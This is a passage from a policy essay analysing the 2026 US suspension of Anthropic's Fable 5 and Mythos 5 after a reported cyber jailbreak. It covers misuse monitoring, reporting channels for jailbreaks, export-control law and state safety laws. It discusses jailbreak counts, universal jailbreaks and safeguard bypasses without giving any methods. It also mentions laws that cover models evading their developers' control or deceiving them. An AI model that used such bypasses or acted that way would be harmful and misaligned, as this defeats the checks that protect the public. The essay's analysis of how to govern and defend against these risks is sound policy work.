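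At those rates, the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful sessions in the invented million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores. The 78% also measures agreement with another AI system, which may be wrong. Still, Zhang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed.

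Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from its own staff's Copilot menu the day after launch because the 30-day retention rule conflicted with its standard of keeping no data, though it continued to offer the model to customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult.

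Anthropic has responded with a system, which it is phasing in from autumn 2026, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their internal business applications. In August, OpenAI was testing an alternative that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

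When a jailbreak report arrives, a developer with a month of prompts can search them for the technique, but one that receives only a signal must rely on the signal having already covered that kind of misuse.

### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, and businesses that had built it into their products had to act at once. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to disable or reroute affected connections, record when access stopped and which model they used instead, and check whether suppliers might still be sending requests to a suspended model.

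Defenders lost Mythos 5 as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Project Glasswing had just grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said that by late May, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. At that pace, a complete halt from 12 to 26 June would have delayed the discovery of about 4,700 serious flaws. The real number was probably far lower, because partners had had Mythos 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. Finding a flaw is also only the first step towards repairing it.

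The suspension also interrupted the search for other weaknesses. 0DIN had run its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 before access ended, but outside researchers had barely started trying their own techniques, so the firm called its count of eleven a minimum.

The suspension had these drawbacks, but it removed any danger the bypass posed, including danger nobody had yet discovered. Whether that justified 19 days of suspension depends on how likely such danger seemed on 12 June and whether a less disruptive response would have worked.

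### Acting before the facts are in

For each day of waiting, the cost of a response can be written as:

*expected daily cost = cost of the response + (chance the bypass is severe × daily harm if it is × share of the harm that remains)*

Suppose a severe bypass would cause $500 million of harm a day, and withdrawing the model would cost $20 million a day. Blocking every request that might concern software security instead would cost $6 million a day and leave 10% of the harm. On the first afternoon, reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the bypass is severe. After two days of tests on harder targets, they lower their estimate to 1%.

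| Response | Expected daily cost at 10% | Expected daily cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $50 million | $5 million |
| Block all software-security requests | $11 million | $6.5 million |
| Withdraw the model | $20 million | $20 million |

At first, withdrawal is much better than doing nothing, but the broad block is better than either. Two days later the best choice is to restore normal service. A modest chance of very great harm would therefore have been enough to justify the officials' acting on 12 June, even without proof that the bypass was severe.

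The same reasoning limits how long a pause should last. Its main benefit is time to run tests, so whoever imposes it should say which tests would end it and when they are due. The government published neither, and the controls lasted 18 days. Some of that time went into training the new classifier. A reviewer who already had evidence that the bypass was harmless would not have needed to wait for it.

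It isn't clear whether either side considered a temporary broad block, though Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with one on biology. A block would have been harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a request to repair code can look just like ordinary programming. To catch the reported technique, it might have had to stop a good part of the coding work customers were paying for. If that had cost $16 million a day instead of $6 million, the block's expected cost at a 10% chance would have been $21 million a day, slightly more than the cost of withdrawal.

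### Whether the same standard would halt all releases

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. There is strong evidence that every model has such jailbreaks. In 0DIN's tests, 130 known techniques worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The government restricted Fable 5, which resisted the most techniques, and left the other two on sale.

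Some known jailbreaks are much broader. CNAS reports that in April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that didn't prevent the model's release.

So Anthropic is right about the standard it describes, but the administration may have been applying a different one. The official who spoke to Axios said other companies' models hadn't passed the bar that Mythos set. A rule that covers only models with exceptional abilities behind their safeguards would not have covered GPT-5.5 or either Opus model. But it would cover more models as other developers reached the same level, and those are the releases developers care about most.

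A developer could also comply with a strict rule and still release models, by giving the dangerous abilities only to vetted users or by training a public model that lacks them. "Halt" therefore overstates what a rule limited to exceptional models would do. Such a rule would mostly stop developers from selling a very capable model to everyone and relying on classifiers to contain it.

The government never applied the standard to the whole industry, so developers' new model releases since June don't refute Anthropic's prediction.

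### Limiting access from the start

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with its strongest cyber features available only to selected testers. Anthropic had similarly divided its June release into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Limiting access at launch disrupts customers less than limiting it later, because they haven't yet built the features into their work. It also gives the developer time to study how trusted users use them.

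Jailbreaks of the public version still matter despite the restriction. If the public and restricted versions share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, a deep enough bypass of the public version could unlock the restricted version's abilities. A bypass can't unlock abilities that a separately trained public model never learned, but the developer then has to train and maintain two models.

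Vetting also excludes many legitimate defenders. Anthropic has since expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also lets business customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks their fixes. Offering the model this way limits what people can do with it as well as who can use it, and could help smaller companies that would never pass vetting.

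### How reports should travel

The Amazon finding reached the White House through a chief executive's phone call, and Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It would be better to start by sending the developer a written report with the prompts, the outputs and the exact model version. The developer would acknowledge the report, reproduce the result, and send the report and its own findings to a designated government office.

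CNAS proposes a standing government process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce an attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and authorise public disclosure. Testing other models would have given officials their own evidence on Anthropic's central claim. CNAS also proposes that the two agencies meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

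Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

Outside researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The company's paid bounty for biology is much more closed. Researchers have to apply, and they can't discuss even a repaired jailbreak without permission. Anthropic sets the reward at its own discretion, using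 an internal marking scheme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of pressure after the suspension, since biology is no less dangerous. They object most to agreements that never expire. A researcher who finds a technique that works on two companies' models may be unable to warn the second company after reporting it to the first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers notify governments and other developers and, after a fix, describe the work in general terms.

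Other developers often have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a technique. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

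Fear of liability may also discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a recorded warning is evidence that a victim could later use in court. The Fable 5 suspension may have made developers more reluctant, because they now know that a report of a narrow jailbreak can lead to a model being taken off the market.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would weaken this incentive, since a developer couldn't make a report disappear by ignoring it. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988 and sets a period for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it. An AI version would hold working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT's existing process, though developers can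 still choose whether to respond.

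## What governments may take into account

A developer can choose its own baseline when it rates a jailbreak, but an official needs legal authority to restrict a model. The law the official uses determines whether it matters that other models can do the same thing, which alternatives count, and who has to produce the evidence.

| Rules | Does availability elsewhere count? | Which alternatives? | Who has to show it? |
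|---|---|---|---|
| US military-intelligence rule, cited in the June order | There is no test for it | None specified | Nobody |
| US law on emerging technologies, also cited in the order | Officials must consider it | Technologies under development abroad | The government |
| US foreign-availability rules | Yes, and it can end a control | Products from outside the United States | The applicant first, then the Commerce Department |
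| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but only for information | Public sources other than foundation models | The developer, in its own risk assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Only through comparison with a reference model | A model with acceptable risks that the developer knows well | The developer |

### The legal basis of the June order

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it gave foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

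Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The test concerns who might get the product, not what else they could get. A Chinese intelligence service might use Fable 5 even if it already had Kimi K2.7. Anthropic could still argue that a risk is hardly "unacceptable" when the product gives those users no new capability, but the Bureau would not have to respond.

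The other ground is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, several agencies must work together to identify these technologies, with a period for public comment. Officials must take into account how the technologies are developing abroad, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. The Commerce Department can then control the identified technologies, including through interim controls such as a letter to one company.

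This ground therefore leaves some room to argue that others can do it too. But officials only have to take foreign development into account, so they could conclude that a Chinese model was just as good and still impose the control.

Officials probably did not carry out this process for Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He was talking about is-informed letters in general, and he may be right about letters under section 744.22. His answer is harder to reconcile with section 4817, which allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the full process, but that reading would let officials skip the comparison with foreign technology whenever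 they considered a case urgent.

The 2018 Act also states a general policy that the United States should use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only to the extent necessary (Counsel Stack, *Statement of policy*). A later paragraph, reproduced on CustomsMobile, adds that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective". This is close to Anthropic's argument, but it is a general observation and doesn't give the Bureau a test to apply to a particular product.

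### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic's customers may have a better legal argument that doesn't depend on other models. Export law traditionally covers handing something over, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but doesn't receive the model.

Mayer Brown points to three opinions the Bureau published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has relied on. Under these opinions, remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the Bureau lacked that power.

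Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion about foreigners inside the United States. The rules count a "release" of technology to these foreigners as an export. But the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works.

The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay finds this response unconvincing because the controls on releases to foreigners inside the country already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

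Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", a category that US sanctions law protects. The essay says the export regulations have no such limit. But section 4817 forbids Commerce from controlling technology described in the same part of the sanctions law, so the argument about informational materials may have some force against one of the order's two grounds.

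A court could decide all of this without considering what Kimi or GPT-5.5 can do. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may find it has nothing left to decide.

### The foreign-availability test

*Part 768* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations sets out a procedure for arguing that a control is pointless because foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. The rules date largely from 1996, and their list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now US allies in NATO.

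To find foreign availability, the Secretary of Commerce has to conclude that a product meets four criteria:

1. It is available in fact to the country in question, either because someone makes it there or because the country can get it from a third country.
2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.
4. It is of comparable quality, which includes its function, technological approach and performance, along with any other feature relevant to the purpose of the control.

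Anyone can ask for an assessment at any time, but has to supply credible evidence, such as a sample of the foreign product or a comparison by an independent laboratory. If the Bureau thinks the evidence is sufficient, it announces the assessment and gathers more evidence, including from the intelligence agencies. The Secretary then has four months to decide.

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce has to lift the control unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months and can be extended by up to another twelve, and the government must use that time to negotiate with the countries that supply the product. If the talks fail to end the foreign supply, the Bureau has to lift the control anyway. Negotiations that could in principle stop a factory from exporting machine tools would probably achieve little with an open-weight model that people have already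 downloaded.

### Applying the test to Kimi K2.7

Kimi K2.7 is the natural candidate because it is the only foreign model Anthropic named in its replication. Availability to China matters most because Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence.

Kimi easily meets the first two criteria because a Chinese company makes it. It probably also meets the third, sufficient quantity. For a country like China, that means enough to meet its military needs, and an open-weight model can be copied without limit, although running many copies takes a lot of computing power.

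Comparable quality is the difficult criterion. Anthropic says Kimi found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit demonstration. But Lutnick's order controlled two whole models, so the Bureau would have to compare Kimi with both on every capability relevant to the control's purpose, including building difficult exploits and carrying out complete attacks. Even Kimi K3, the next version, remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks when the UK and US governments tested it.

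Anthropic would also be a more awkward applicant than the security experts who disagreed, because it had advertised Mythos 5 as the best model in the world for this work.

Anthropic might have had more success if it had asked for an assessment of Fable 5 alone, as customers could use it. With the safeguards working, Fable 5 hardly helps with hacking, so Kimi might help as much or more. Commerce would answer that the control exists because of the abilities the safeguards block. Settling that under the procedure would require a test of how far the bypass went.

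GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the closest rivals that Anthropic named, don't count as alternatives under export law because they are American. This rule generally makes sense, since the government can control American products too. But in June it hadn't restricted either model. A foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could immediately switch to GPT-5.5, which was the easiest alternative to use even though the law ignores it.

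It is also unclear whether the procedure applies to an order like this one, because it covers only products controlled for "national security purposes". Section 4817 fits that description, but section 744.22 is a rule about who might use a product. The definition of comparable quality also refers to a product's characteristics as given on the Commerce Control List, the Bureau's catalogue of controlled goods. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the Trump administration dropped the planned entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025. Without a relevant entry, the Bureau would have no official list of features to compare.

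Neither that essay nor Mayer Brown's account mentions anyone asking for an assessment over Fable 5. Anthropic had little reason to try, since the controls lasted 18 days and the Secretary would have had four months to decide. Commerce's technical advisory committees have a faster route for products within their expertise, with a decision due in 90 days. Moussouris sits on one of these committees, but 90 days is still far longer than the controls lasted.

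### Public information in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the largest models, mainly by making them publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under both laws, it matters whether information is already public, but other AI models don't count as public sources.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

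- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The definition then excludes any risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so the term covers GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as well as Fable 5.

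If a jailbroken model explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer can leave that information out of its assessment when a textbook contains much the same explanation, but not when the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Otherwise, two companies could each dismiss a dangerous answer because the other's model gives it too.

The rule can also exaggerate how much a model adds. If ten open-weight models already provide the same dangerous information, an eleventh makes little difference to an attacker, yet the exclusion doesn't apply. The distinction could also weaken over time. Once someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, that website becomes a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer may be able to rely on it.

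A developer might still raise the comparison with other models by arguing that its model didn't "materially contribute" if the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. The law doesn't define the phrase, but in ordinary language someone who sells a burglar a crowbar has contributed to the burglary even if the shop next door sells crowbars too. Allowing the argument would also make much of the exclusion's careful wording pointless.

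New York's legislature used the same definition and exclusion in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in March 2026, replacing much of a law she had signed three months earlier. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version closely follows California's law in many respects.

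Under one provision of New York's law, nothing in the section on violations prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. After an attack, a developer could therefore argue that the attacker had relied on someone else's model. The developer would need evidence of which model the attacker used, not just proof that several were capable of helping with the attack.

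### What these laws would have meant for the Amazon finding

The exclusion would cover the publicly known flaws in Amazon's tests but not the planted ones, because nobody had published those. It would cover the exploit code only if something similar was available from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's finding that every model it tested could write the same code would not count toward this.

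None of this would have decided the matter, because the finding was far from a catastrophic risk. The laws cover cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but Amazon's researchers did several steps by hand. A technique that let Fable 5 attack a power grid on its own could count as a catastrophic risk.

The developer probably also didn't have to report the researchers' discovery to California or New York as a safety incident. Incidents under both states' laws mostly involve actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak before anyone uses it therefore often doesn't have to report it under these provisions. When an incident does have to be reported, developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in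 New York, or 24 hours in either state if it poses an imminent danger to life.

Both laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

A company could face legal trouble if it wrongly claims that a jailbreak adds nothing to what other models can already do. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the bypasses it knew of gave no "Mythos-specific uplift". If a company said this about a bypass that unlocked autonomous attacks, a prosecutor could argue that it had misled the public about a catastrophic risk. Proper records of how it compared the models would make it much easier for the company to show that it had acted in good faith.

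### Reference models in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer that can show its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk can skip some of the usual work, such as arranging an outside evaluation.

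A model can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the Code appeared or has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen, and the two models must have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

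Anthropic made a similar-sounding claim on 12 June, when it wrote that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That wouldn't be enough under the Code. GPT-5.5 would be a difficult reference model for Anthropic because a company rarely knows enough about the inner workings of a rival's model. Anthropic knows Opus 4.8 very well, but the model underneath Fable 5 completed more than twice as many of Irregular's simulated attacks. Anthropic would need to rely on Fable's safeguards to make up the difference, but the Code also requires that the new model not be more capable in the relevant respects.

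A developer can use a reference model to show more easily that a risk is acceptable. The argument that rival models pose the same risk can succeed even when that risk is unacceptable, because it shows only that removing one model wouldn't help. If every model on the market could help a beginner make a biological weapon, each would add little marginal risk, but none would be a suitable reference model under the Code.

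### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and officials would help them choose "trusted partners" for early access. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* describes the purpose as vetting the models for national security risks.

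A review before launch disrupts customers less than a recall. But S&P Global and Gulf News describe arrangements for sharing models, not a standard for judging them. A reviewer who found a narrow jailbreak during those 30 days would still have to decide what to compare it with. The joint framework for judging jailbreaks that Anthropic and officials reportedly discussed in June could provide that standard.

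Companies have good reason to take part even though the system is voluntary. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what the government could do if the next developer didn't come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer may reasonably conclude that it is more likely to receive a letter like Lutnick's if it skips the review.

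Other events in June suggest the same. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote in a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. The executive order had created no general duty to get approval.

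### The government's own tests

At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When she pressed him on whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models.

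S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't include any results from the Center. Anthropic says the US government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But as Anthropic describes them, those tests and the Center's later ones measured how strong the safeguards were, not what rival models could do.

Kessler's answer is consistent with Anthropic's complaint that it received only verbal evidence, since the government could have made an assessment without sharing it. But Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time to evaluate Amazon's finding. Kessler may have meant that officials had already assessed the model's abilities and treated the bypass as a sign that its safeguards couldn't contain them. That would fit the government's case as Sacks made it, but it would also mean that officials had good evidence about how dangerous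 the model was and much weaker evidence about how far the bypass went.

If the Center tested jailbreaks on other developers' models too, as CNAS proposes, officials could also use the results to assess foreign availability. The Center would be less open to accusations of bias than a developer would, although it belongs to the department that issued the order.

### Who should have to prove what

Officials can have good reason to act without complete proof, because a severe bypass could do great harm while they wait. A private letter also lets the government act without alerting attackers that there is something worth looking for. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the order's legal basis, still thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

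The administration also cited Anthropic's conduct as a reason. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's claim that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported flaws had damaged the government's trust. Trust matters because officials have to rely on the developer for much of what they know about its safeguards. But a company can't disprove recklessness by showing that Kimi finds the same bugs. If the company's attitude was the real problem, officials needed to tell it what they wanted it to do.

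Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that Commerce should have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have similar weaknesses. Officials would themselves have had to compare the model with others to address the last point.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is more concerned with the precedents that single decisions set. He accepts that regulation of a new technology often starts with such decisions, because events move faster than rule-making. But together they can start to work like a rule that nobody debated. This is a particular problem for the question of availability elsewhere because Lutnick gave no reasons, so another developer can't tell whether Anthropic's comparison with other models persuaded him, failed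 to persuade him or never came up.

Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right, but a published standard wouldn't have to add new restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and list them in a temporary category that already exists in the export regulations. Developers would then know which abilities concerned the government, and a jailbreak that unlocked none of them would be much easier to dismiss.

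The foreign-availability rules also divide the burden of proof sensibly, though they are too slow for this purpose. The company provides credible evidence that the same item is available elsewhere, and the agency must check it, decide by a deadline and publish the outcome. A version for jailbreaks could let officials restrict a model at once, but give them days instead of months to check the developer's comparison with other models. To keep the restriction after the deadline, the government would have to explain why the comparison did not justify lifting it, in a classified version if necessary.

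Such a process would also need to count American models, which the foreign-availability rules leave out. Otherwise officials could restrict one company's model while a rival's model with the same abilities stayed on sale to the same foreign users. If officials thought those abilities were too dangerous to export, they would need to restrict both models to be consistent.
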